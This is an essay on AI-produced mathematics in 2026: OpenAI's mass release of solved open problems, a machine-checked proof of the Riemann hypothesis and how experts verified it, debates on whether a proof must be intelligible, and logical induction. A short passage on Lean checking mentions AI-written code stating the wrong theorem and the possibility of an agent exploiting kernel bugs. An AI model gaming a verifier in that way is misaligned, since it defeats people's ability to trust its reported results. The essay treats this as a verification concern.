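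2. For a wide range of mathematical theories, this general problem is extremely hard.
3. If a problem is that hard, no hardware that people can build and use will solve it in general.

They conclude that advances in AI will not radically change the fact that significant open questions are inherently difficult to settle.

There is strong evidence that the general problem is hard. Church and Turing proved that no program can solve it for first-order logic, in which mathematicians can state axioms for all of contemporary mathematics. The problem is hard even for much weaker theories. Since the 1920s logicians have had a method for settling any statement about whole numbers that involves addition but not multiplication, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that any such method takes longer than exponential time on some of these statements. Rabin concluded in 1974 that even rather short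 statements will very often have no proof of practical length. The claim about hardware also seems right, because AI models run on fast but conventional chips, to which the same theorems apply.

The first premise is the weak point, because the general problem has infinitely many cases, whereas mathematicians want to settle particular statements. Dean and Naibo recognise this in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*. They say their argument could become obsolete if machines succeeded so often that the cases people care about appeared to be within reach. They did not think this had happened, and gave two reasons for discounting the successes up to then.

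One reason was that machines had mostly used brute force, generating and testing possibilities without using the mathematical content of the question as a guide. In 2016, for instance, a program showed that anyone who colours the whole numbers up to 7,825 red or blue must give the same colour to three numbers with a² + b² = c². The proof took up about 200 terabytes.

The other reason was the logical form of the statements the machines had settled. These were equivalent to "there is a number with this property", where a program can easily test any given number. If such a claim is true, trying 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually confirm it. But Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is about infinitely many numbers, so testing individual numbers could never confirm it. Dean and Naibo knew of no significant open question of this kind that a machine had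 settled. They admitted that brute force might still settle one in principle, because "this statement has a proof" is a claim that something exists.

### OpenAI's results of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the papers fell into 372 groups and that OpenAI had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count each group as one problem and say that the model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech et al. consider normal for research at this level.

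The solved problems include some that Dean and Naibo would have to call significant. One paper concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin sliver at the edge of the region where they might lie. The paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Another paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, if P is not equal to NP, even finding a good approximation is infeasible in general for many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called the day of the release one of the biggest in mathematical history.

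The model succeeded despite the logical form of the statements. The theorem about the zeta function covers infinitely many zeros, so nobody could confirm it by checking them one by one. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples, the kind of result that a search through cases might produce. Some of the others claim that something exists, such as a method of multiplying whole numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, but even these need an argument that covers numbers of every size.

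Brute force does not explain the results either. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. Twenty million tokens are not enough to list every string of 25 binary symbols, let alone every possible proof. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The model must have been choosing steps that suited the problem. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, told Aaronson that the conjecture's proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code".

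However, OpenAI released no results from the model for more than 90% of the problems, and the model fully solved only about 6%. Some of the successes took much more than three hours. OpenAI did not get the zeta function result by its standard procedure, and the later proof of the full Riemann hypothesis took months of expert-guided work, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). So open questions have not become easy in general, and the October results are not evidence that Gödel's φ(n) grows slowly.

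Some of the solved problems may never have been as hard as people thought. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that once a problem has a reputation for being hard, experts and students may spend less time on it, so the reputation sustains itself. He expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. His explanation is plausible for some of the 372 but difficult to test, because problems tend to look easier once they are solved.

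Worst-case difficulty was probably never a good guide to the questions mathematicians care about. The theorems guarantee that every method will fail, or take impossibly long, on some statements, but they do not show that any particular famous conjecture is one of them. They apply to people as well, as Dean and Naibo point out, and people have been settling famous conjectures for centuries. Mathematicians also prefer questions that connect with things they already understand, which may make a manageable proof more likely. Computational difficulty matters more directly in cryptography, where people choose problems because they are hard to solve.

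Dean and Naibo are still right that no machine will have a method for settling every mathematical question. But they also concluded that AI would not radically change how difficult it is to settle significant ones, which is hard to maintain when a model can settle several hundred open problems for perhaps $1,000 or less each. A logician who commented on their summary had already objected that machines can be much faster than people even on inherently difficult problems. The model produced no published result on about 3,600 problems, and nobody knows how many of those have proofs that a longer search would find.

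## Who knows a theorem that no person understands

OpenAI released its October results as papers, which mathematicians could at least try to read. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November as Lean code, with a four-page note that describes the argument only in fragments. Within a day Lean experts were confident that the proof was correct, but nobody could explain it from beginning to end, so if anyone knew then that the hypothesis was true, they didn't understand why.

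### Seventeen million lines of code

The Riemann hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that thousands of published results assume it. The code for the claimed proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files and no comments. It also proves four theorems that extend the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in arithmetic progressions, such as the primes that end in 7.

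Alpöge traces the argument to a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a similar problem about curves over finite number systems. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, even if a zero of multiplicity m is counted m times. So if every point on a list is a zero of multiplicity at least m, the list has at most d/m points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one mathematical setting to another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the chain's length, which is √X for a sum over prime powers up to X.

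Alpöge admits that he released the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. He wrote that a prose version had reached more than 250,000 pages and that posting it would have been inappropriate. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and said he had deliberately made the document as long as he could. It is actually about 60,000 pages long.

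### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how to judge a proof like this in a post on his blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He listed four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI system wrote it.

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
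3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a different one with the same name?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?

Buzzard uses a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can go wrong. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The Lean version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. A Lean expert would notice this error at once, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code in October, Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

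The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers Buzzard's other questions. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Volunteers then wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

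Bugs were a more serious worry. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to check every step of a proof. In July 2026 the kernel accepted a proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Paulson (2026) explains in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that the proof was wrong and exploited a bug in the kernel. Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the proof, and a second checker adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

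Lean's developers responded with new checkers, including one called con-leche. Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent relative to set theory, under heavy supervision from the programmer Joachim Breitner, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026). Another checker, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into a different programming language, so a bug in Lean's own compiler is unlikely to affect both. This is somewhat circular because Claude worked on both the Riemann proof and con-leche, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. But con-leche was only one of several checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

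Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, describes his own check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He compiled all 175,187 files, and Lean's kernel accepted every one. Nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, lemmas and other items) that the five theorems depend on and found no errors. He also confirmed that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that simply assumes the hypothesis as an extra axiom.

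On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. A few of the longest runs were still going the next morning, according to Maier, but no check had rejected it.

### What people had on 21 November

A proof can give someone a true belief, a justification for it, a reason she can check for herself, and an understanding of why the theorem is true. Alpöge's code gave people only some of these.

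Many mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so they had a true belief before the code existed. They also had some justification, since computers had found trillions of the zeta function's zeros, all with real part 1/2 as the hypothesis requires. But number theorists have good reason to distrust such evidence, even from trillions of cases. A standard formula overestimates the number of primes up to every value anyone has tested directly, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it sometimes underestimates it. The lowest value where this is known to happen is near 10³¹⁶.

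The checks of 21 November provided a far better justification. To doubt the hypothesis after that, someone would have to suppose either that several checkers shared an error on which the proof happened to depend, or that experts had misread a short and well-known definition. By the traditional definition, people who believed the hypothesis because of these checks knew it was true. So did people who had read about the checks and had good reason to trust the reports.

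People could check the reason for themselves only in a limited sense. Rubinstein published his scripts, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat his check without taking his word for it. They still have to trust the checker and the computer, because they can't follow the proof line by line. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take more than 16 years, and Lean fills in many steps that the lines leave out.

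Maier wrote that no one, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked this result the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results from the same day. But understanding comes in degrees, and Alpöge could describe the strategy and its origins, which someone who had only run the checker could not.

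### Explanations since then

Human understanding improved quickly. By 22 November Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models. It covers only the zeta function and aims to present the argument in the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, and reduces that bound to thirteen other hypotheses that it does not prove.

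On 25 November Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude released a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. One edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original's length. Another, meant to be easier to read, has about 300,000. Rubinstein checked the shorter edition the next day, and six kernels accepted it. At ten seconds a line, a person could read the longer edition in three and a half months. Following the argument would take longer, but it would no longer be absurd to try.

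Mathematicians clearly want an explanation. On 1 December, hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The next day, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that builds on the work of Sernau and Rubinstein but still does not derive one of the arithmetic bounds it needs. So in early December, Rubinstein and Holtz could both explain how the hypothesis follows from certain estimates, but neither had written out a proof of all of them for human readers.

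### Whether a proof must be intelligible

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede deny that Alpöge's code is a proof in the full sense. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem that does not rest on anyone's word. In principle, a person can go back and check it alone.
2. A proof can do this only if it is intelligible and shareable, so that mathematicians can grasp its ideas and pass them on.
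3. A formal proof can be valid without being intelligible to anyone.
4. The Riemann code is not intelligible.

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which shows people what makes the theorem true. They think a genuine proof is both. In the past, mathematicians rarely had to choose, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first grasping the main ideas. An AI system can now produce the logical proof alone, which they call an answer but not a solution. They conclude that code containing only the logical proof does not do what a proof is for. They had earlier made a similar case about OpenAI's answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

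The weak premise is that only an intelligible proof can give people reasons that don't depend on someone's word. A person who runs a checker on her own computer has such a reason, even if she doesn't understand the proof. De Toffoli and Duede accept that a formal proof "secures certainty", and if it does, it justifies belief. Their argument shows that the code lacks something mathematicians want from a proof, but not that nobody knew the theorem on 21 November.

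Whether the code counts as a proof then depends mostly on how we define "proof". As De Toffoli and Duede use the word, the Riemann hypothesis will have a genuine proof only when mathematicians understand the argument, perhaps years after they became certain of the result. That sounds odd, but it reasonably describes the work of Rubinstein and Holtz, who are working to turn the answer into an argument that mathematicians understand.

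De Toffoli and Duede also recognise the opposite danger, that an argument may convey a great idea without establishing the theorem. An example appeared on the same day as Alpöge's code, when the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Torres recounts that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Although the draft was written for people to read, its readers were not entitled to believe its conclusion.

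Weatherall and Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that a proof doesn't have to be formally correct to be valuable as a source of knowledge, and that formal correctness doesn't guarantee this value. The first claim is convincing, since mathematicians have learned a great deal from flawed proofs. The second is harder to accept for the Riemann code, which settled the question before it explained anything.

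Releasing a readable paper alongside the code does not always solve the problem. Torres also describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof OpenAI released for its Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof. Checking the Lean proof may therefore justify belief in the theorem but not in the written explanation.

### Instruments and colleagues

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) compares proofs with computer programs. About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements in which each statement B either is an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A then B". This definition does not require a reader. Church and Turing gave a similar formal definition of computation. Today anyone can train a neural network that beats a grandmaster at chess, although nobody can explain from the numbers inside it what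 it has learned about the game. People still call it a program because they judge programs by what they do.

Mathematicians officially accept Hilbert's definition. Nesterov thinks it has let them boast that mathematical truth is absolute, whereas scientists have to trust that somebody did an experiment correctly. He calls this "a convenient lie". As far as he knows, no mathematician has ever submitted an article whose proofs strictly follow Hilbert's rules. Ordinary proofs leave gaps for readers to fill, so in practice mathematicians also depend on their community's judgement.

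This makes it harder to object to a proof on the grounds that people have to trust a checker. An astronomer learns about distant galaxies from a telescope whose electronics she may not understand. She has good reason to believe what it shows if people have tested it and other telescopes show the same thing. The people who checked the Riemann proof were in a similar position. The Collatz episode was like the discovery of a fault in an instrument, which led the manufacturer to improve it.

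People also rely on colleagues. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians will likewise interpret what AI systems produce.

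The comparison with colleagues is weaker than the one with instruments. A mathematician who relies on the classification can assume that someone once understood each part and has written it up or can be asked about it. On 21 November, the Riemann proof had large parts that no person had ever understood. Belief in the proof was justified because the checkers were reliable, not because people had seen why each step was true.

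### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers had a similar argument half a century ago. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that if some maps needed five colours, one with the fewest regions would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show, in about 1,200 hours, that none of these arrangements can occur in such a map. The calculations were too long for anyone to check by hand.

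Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the four-colour theorem changes what mathematicians mean by proof. He thought traditional proofs are convincing, formalisable and surveyable. A proof is surveyable if a person can check the whole argument, and Appel and Haken's proof was not. Anyone who believed the theorem had to rely on a computer experiment, so Tymoczko concluded that mathematics now contained partly empirical knowledge.

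Tymoczko imagined mathematicians on Mars who come to trust a genius called Simon. Simon proves many theorems that the others can check, then begins to announce results whose proofs are too long for them to check, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted argument. The story shows why trust alone is not a proof. But a computer's calculation differs from Simon's announcements because a mathematician can rerun it and study how the machine works. The Lean code differs even more because it contains every step and several different programs have checked it.

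Paul Teller replied that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it is not part of what makes something a proof, so mathematicians who start to use computers change how they check proofs and not their concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected that traditional proofs had always depended on empirical assumptions. Someone who does a long calculation on paper relies on her memory, her eyesight and the ink staying in place. Computers may make this dependence more obvious.

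Teller, Detlefsen and Luker had the stronger case on justification, and mathematicians now treat the four-colour theorem as known. Buzzard notes in *The rise of formalism in mathematics* that Georges Gonthier formally verified it in 2004, which removed most of the remaining doubt about Appel and Haken's programs. But Tymoczko was right that the proof lacked something. It shows that no map needs a fifth colour but gives no short reason why four should be enough, and formal verification did not supply one.

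The precedent supports the claim that people can know that the Riemann hypothesis is true because a machine has checked the proof. It is less helpful about understanding, because Appel and Haken understood their strategy and left only the individual cases to the computer. In November 2026, the parts of the Riemann proof that nobody understood included some of its main ideas.

### Solving and understanding

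Many mathematicians care more about this loss of understanding than about whether to trust Lean. In September 2026, before the October results and the Riemann proof, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration about AI companies' efforts to solve famous problems. One of them, Terence Tao, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists accept that AI systems can now solve major open problems, but they describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

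The proxy used to work well because a solution usually brought new ideas, which others would discuss and simplify until they were ready for a textbook. The medallists worry that AI companies now produce solutions faster than people can do this work, and that large numbers of results marked only true or false "could destroy fertile ground". They also want to protect the way students learn to do research, which depends on suitable problems and on conversations with other mathematicians.

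People can learn a lot even from a failed attempt at a problem. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, gives an example in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started with the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. These differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. Gowers discovered that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant, n! (here 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He made no progress on Fermat's theorem, but he learned something he would not have learned from a certificate that the theorem is true.

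*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) had made a similar case in April. Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, contrasts "official math", in which people derive theorems from axioms, with "secret math", the intuitions and mental techniques that let them do it. One of the results he is proudest of was easy to prove once he had the right definitions, but it was hard to sense that some such theorem should exist and to find concepts that made it easy to state. He later used one of these definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. Settling it did far more for his reputation, although he thinks the definitions were the better mathematics.

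Nguyen agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He thinks what counts as understanding has changed before, as mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation and later to computer-assisted proofs. The quick shortening of the proof from 17 million lines to 300,000 gives him some support, since AI systems can help explain proofs as well as produce them. But it also shows that proving a theorem and explaining the proof are separate tasks, and a company that wants a famous result can stop after the proof.

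None of this counts against the view that people know the Riemann hypothesis. The medallists and Bessis are talking about the purpose of mathematics, and someone can know a theorem without grasping most of what makes it valuable.

### Whether Claude knows the theorem

It is harder to say whether Claude knows that the hypothesis is true. Knowledge, as traditionally defined, requires belief, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. If believing something roughly means being disposed to act on it, as Stalnaker suggests, Claude may qualify in a limited way, since a system that proves a lemma and then relies on it in later steps treats the lemma as true. People who think belief requires consciousness or a stake in the outcome will not accept this.

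It is also unclear what "Claude" refers to. A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay the same while people use it. So the model would not remember the proof in a new session unless it could read its notes or files, or its developers trained it on them. By Alpöge's timeline, the work ran from 6 October to 16 November, presumably over many sessions, and 17 million lines are far too many for current models to read at once. Probably no single session contained the whole argument. If anything on the machine's side knew the theorem, it may have been the model together with its files, much as a community of mathematicians knows the classification of finite simple groups.

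Claude's justification would also come largely from Lean. Language models sometimes write down steps that they can recognise as invalid, so their confidence in a very long informal argument is not a good reason to believe its conclusion. Claude would have good reason to believe the theorem because Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and Alpöge, Rubinstein and anyone else who runs the check would have the same reason.

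If understanding a proof means being able to explain it, simplify it and adapt its ideas, there is some evidence that Claude understood parts of this one, perhaps better than the people involved. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that it is the expert on parts of the argument he can only paraphrase. Claude also helped Sernau shorten the proof by a factor of more than 200, though some of that may have come from removing repetition.

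Its explanations were less impressive. The prose version began its first theorem by noting that a real number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. Alpöge warned that his summary of the more technical parts, paraphrased from Claude, might make no sense. Deutsch, who thinks explanation is central to knowledge, would presumably give this failure a lot of weight. But writing badly for human readers does not prove a lack of understanding, since great mathematicians can lecture badly too.

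People's knowledge of the theorem doesn't depend on whether the system that wrote the proof believed or understood anything, because the proof assistant's kernel checks the same steps either way.

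## Degrees of belief in what has not been proved

Many mathematicians thought the Riemann hypothesis was probably true long before Alpöge released his Lean proof in November 2026. Aaronson still gives "P is not equal to NP" a probability of 96%. Such probabilities seem sensible, since mathematicians have to decide which conjectures to work on before they have proofs. But ordinary probability theory doesn't allow them, because it requires every theorem to have a probability of 1 from the start.

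### Coherence and learning by thinking

A person's degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Skipper and Bjerring trace logical omniscience in this theory to two rules that coherent people follow:

- If A entails B, they are at least as confident of B as of A.
- They give every logical truth a probability of 1.

These rules apply however hard it is to see that one claim entails another. In easy cases this seems harmless. For example, someone who is 80% sure that it is raining should be at least 80% sure that it is raining or snowing. Garrabrant and colleagues give a harder case, the 87,653rd digit of π. The axioms of arithmetic entail either that this digit is a 7 or that it isn't, so a coherent person must be at least as sure of the correct answer as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. She can't give a 7 one chance in ten, even if she hasn't calculated the digit.

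A coherent person can't learn anything by calculating. In Bayesian probability theory, people learn by conditioning, which means replacing the probability of each statement with its probability given a fact they have discovered. Conditioning on something that already has a probability of 1 changes nothing, and a coherent person gives every theorem a probability of 1, so a proof could never change her mind. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Many people were tempted to become more confident of the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. They can't use probability theory to work out how much more confident to be, because a coherent person would have been certain of Zhang's theorem all along.

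The best-known argument for coherence is that someone with incoherent degrees of belief can be sold a Dutch book, a set of bets that she considers fair but that is bound to lose her money. Suppose a student thinks 50 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if 8051 is prime. A bookmaker who knows that 8051 = 83 × 97 can sell her a hundred tickets, and she will lose $50. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out that the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the student doesn't. She can be safe from every such bookmaker only if she is logically omniscient, which is too much to require of real people. The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1967 that the theory requires someone who bets on a remote digit of π to calculate it first, even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

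### Good, Hacking and Garber

The statistician I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that coherence requires logical omniscience. He proposed a weaker condition that lets limited reasoners change their probabilities as they calculate. For example, about one in nine whole numbers near 8051 is prime, so before calculating, a student might give "8051 is prime" a probability of 11%. When she notices that 8051 is odd, she can double this to 22%, because she has ruled out half the numbers but none of the primes. Ruling out 3, 5 and 7 as factors brings the probability to about 49%. It keeps rising until she finds that 83 is a factor, when it drops to 0. Each of these probabilities was reasonable given how much she had calculated at the time.

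In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a "slightly more realistic" theory. He called a statement personally possible for someone if she doesn't know it is false. A personally entails B for her if "A and not-B" is not personally possible. He kept the two rules of coherence but replaced entailment with personal entailment. A student who has not factored 8051 may then be unsure whether it is prime. Hacking didn't even assume that people know what follows from their knowledge by modus ponens, because he thought that would bring them "disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge".

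This avoids omniscience, but a person can miss any consequence, however obvious. Hacking hoped that a more modest betting argument would help, one in which the bookmaker knows no more than the person does. Eells replied that such a bookmaker could not exploit an incoherence the person had missed, so the person would count as rational as long as she never noticed her mistakes.

In 1983 Daniel Garber, another philosopher, tried to solve a problem about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the extra shift, and physicists took this as strong evidence for his theory. But they were already certain of the shift, so conditioning on it could not make the theory more probable. Garber argued that physicists had learned a logical fact,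 that the theory entails the shift. His account therefore allows for uncertainty about sentences of the form "A entails B".

Suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 10%. If the theory is true, she thinks there is a 60% chance that it entails the shift, and if it is false, a 10% chance. Her probability that the theory entails the shift is therefore 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 15%. When she learns that it does, her probability for the theory rises to 0.06/0.15, or 40%.

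Garber limited people to a language suited to the problem they were working on, but they still had to be certain of every logical truth in that language. Eells objected that some of these truths are extremely complicated. Skipper and Bjerring add that people usually miss consequences because they lack time and mental resources, and a smaller language does not represent those limits. Hacking and Garber allowed uncertainty about logic but did not explain which probabilities are reasonable before there is a proof, so the source of the physicist's 60% and 10% remains unexplained.

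### A market in unproved statements

Logical induction is an attempt to answer that question. Garrabrant and his colleagues, who were then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation in California, kept the idea of a betting opponent but limited the opponent's computing power instead of its knowledge. They describe a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market:

1. Each statement in a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share on day n is the reasoner's degree of belief on that day, and the reasoner has to buy and sell at that price.
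2. A deductive process publishes a growing list of proved statements. For example, on day n the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
3. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares. On day n, a trader has to work out its strategy in a number of steps that is at most polynomial in n. The strategy is a rule that gives the size of each order for any prices the market might set.
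4. A valuation of a trader's holdings assumes that certain statements are true and the rest false. It has to agree with the list of proved statements and with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to how much it loses on any such valuation, on any day, but no limit to how much it gains.
5. The logical induction criterion is that no feasible trader exploits the market. A series of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

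Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process proves the statement on day 20, the trader has risked $10 by then. After that it gains 50 cents every day, so it exploits the market.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms entail "A or B" but don't settle which is true. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, every valuation makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

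This test is stricter than Hacking's. His bookmaker could not use a mistake that the person had missed, but a feasible trader can use any pattern that a program can find in polynomial time, whether or not the reasoner has noticed it. The test still does not require omniscience, because it excludes traders that would need infeasible computation to find a mistake.

### How the algorithm sets prices

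It isn't obvious that such prices exist, because the prices depend on the traders' orders and the orders depend on the prices. Consider the statement "The price of this statement today is below 50 cents." It is true if the price is 40 cents, so traders should buy, and false if the price is 60 cents, so they should sell. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents will trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

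The same idea works for several traders. Suppose that at price p one trader orders 10 × (0.9 − p) shares and another orders 30 × (0.5 − p), where a negative order is a sale. At a price of 0.6, the first buys three shares and the second sells three, so their orders cancel out.

The full algorithm does something similar for every feasible trader:

1. It lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and runs each program only for the number of steps that the polynomial allows. Every feasible trader appears somewhere on this list.
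2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could lose more than the copy's budget.
3. It adds up the orders of all these copies to make one combined trader. The copy of the kth trader with budget b has a weight of 2^(−k−b), so the combined trader can never lose more than $2. One more trader from the list joins each day. If any feasible trader exploits the market, so does the combined trader.
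4. On day n, it looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. These gains add up to less than $1 however long the market runs, so the combined trader does not exploit the market, and nor does any feasible trader.

The algorithm can always find such prices because of a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. If we adjust each price by adding the number of shares that the combined trader orders, keeping the price between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm tries one list of prices after another until it finds one close enough.

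### Betting on the digits of π

Suppose that for each day there is a statement that a certain digit of π is a 7, and that the digit is too far along for anyone to calculate by that day. About one in ten of these statements should be true. Suppose also that no feasible method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a series of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Nobody has proved this about π, but it seems likely.

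If the market prices each statement at 0.5, a trader who sells a share receives 50 cents and will owe $1 if the digit is a 7. The trader gains 50 cents nine times out of ten and loses 50 cents otherwise, for an average gain of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 40 cents a share. After a thousand sales, once the deductive process has settled all the digits, the trader should be about $400 ahead.

The trader also has to limit its risk. If it sold a thousand shares before the deductive process had settled any of the digits, there would be a valuation on which all of them were 7s and the trader was $500 in debt. It therefore waits for the deductive process to settle one digit before selling a share in another. This may take a very long time, but the criterion sets no deadline for making profits. The trader may lose money for a while, but its net loss is limited because in the long run only one in ten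 of the digits is a 7.

So a market that kept pricing these statements at 0.5 would not meet the criterion. A trader could still gain an average of 10 cents a share by selling at 0.2, or 5 cents by buying at 0.05, so the prices must approach 0.1. Once the deductive process settles a digit, the price of the statement about it goes to 0 or 1.

Prices like these also give one measure of how much a reasoner learns from a proof. If we calculate semantic information from the price just before the proof, discovering that one of these digits is a 7 carries about 3.3 bits. Aaronson is already 96% sure that P is not equal to NP, so by this measure a proof would give him only about 0.06 bits, and a disproof about 4.6. But mathematicians would learn far more from a proof than the measure captures, because they would find out why the statement is true.

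### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many theorems about logical inductors, usually by describing a trader who would get rich if the theorem were false. For example, the price of every statement settles to a limit. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 each time. The limiting prices are also coherent, so the price of every provable statement approaches $1.

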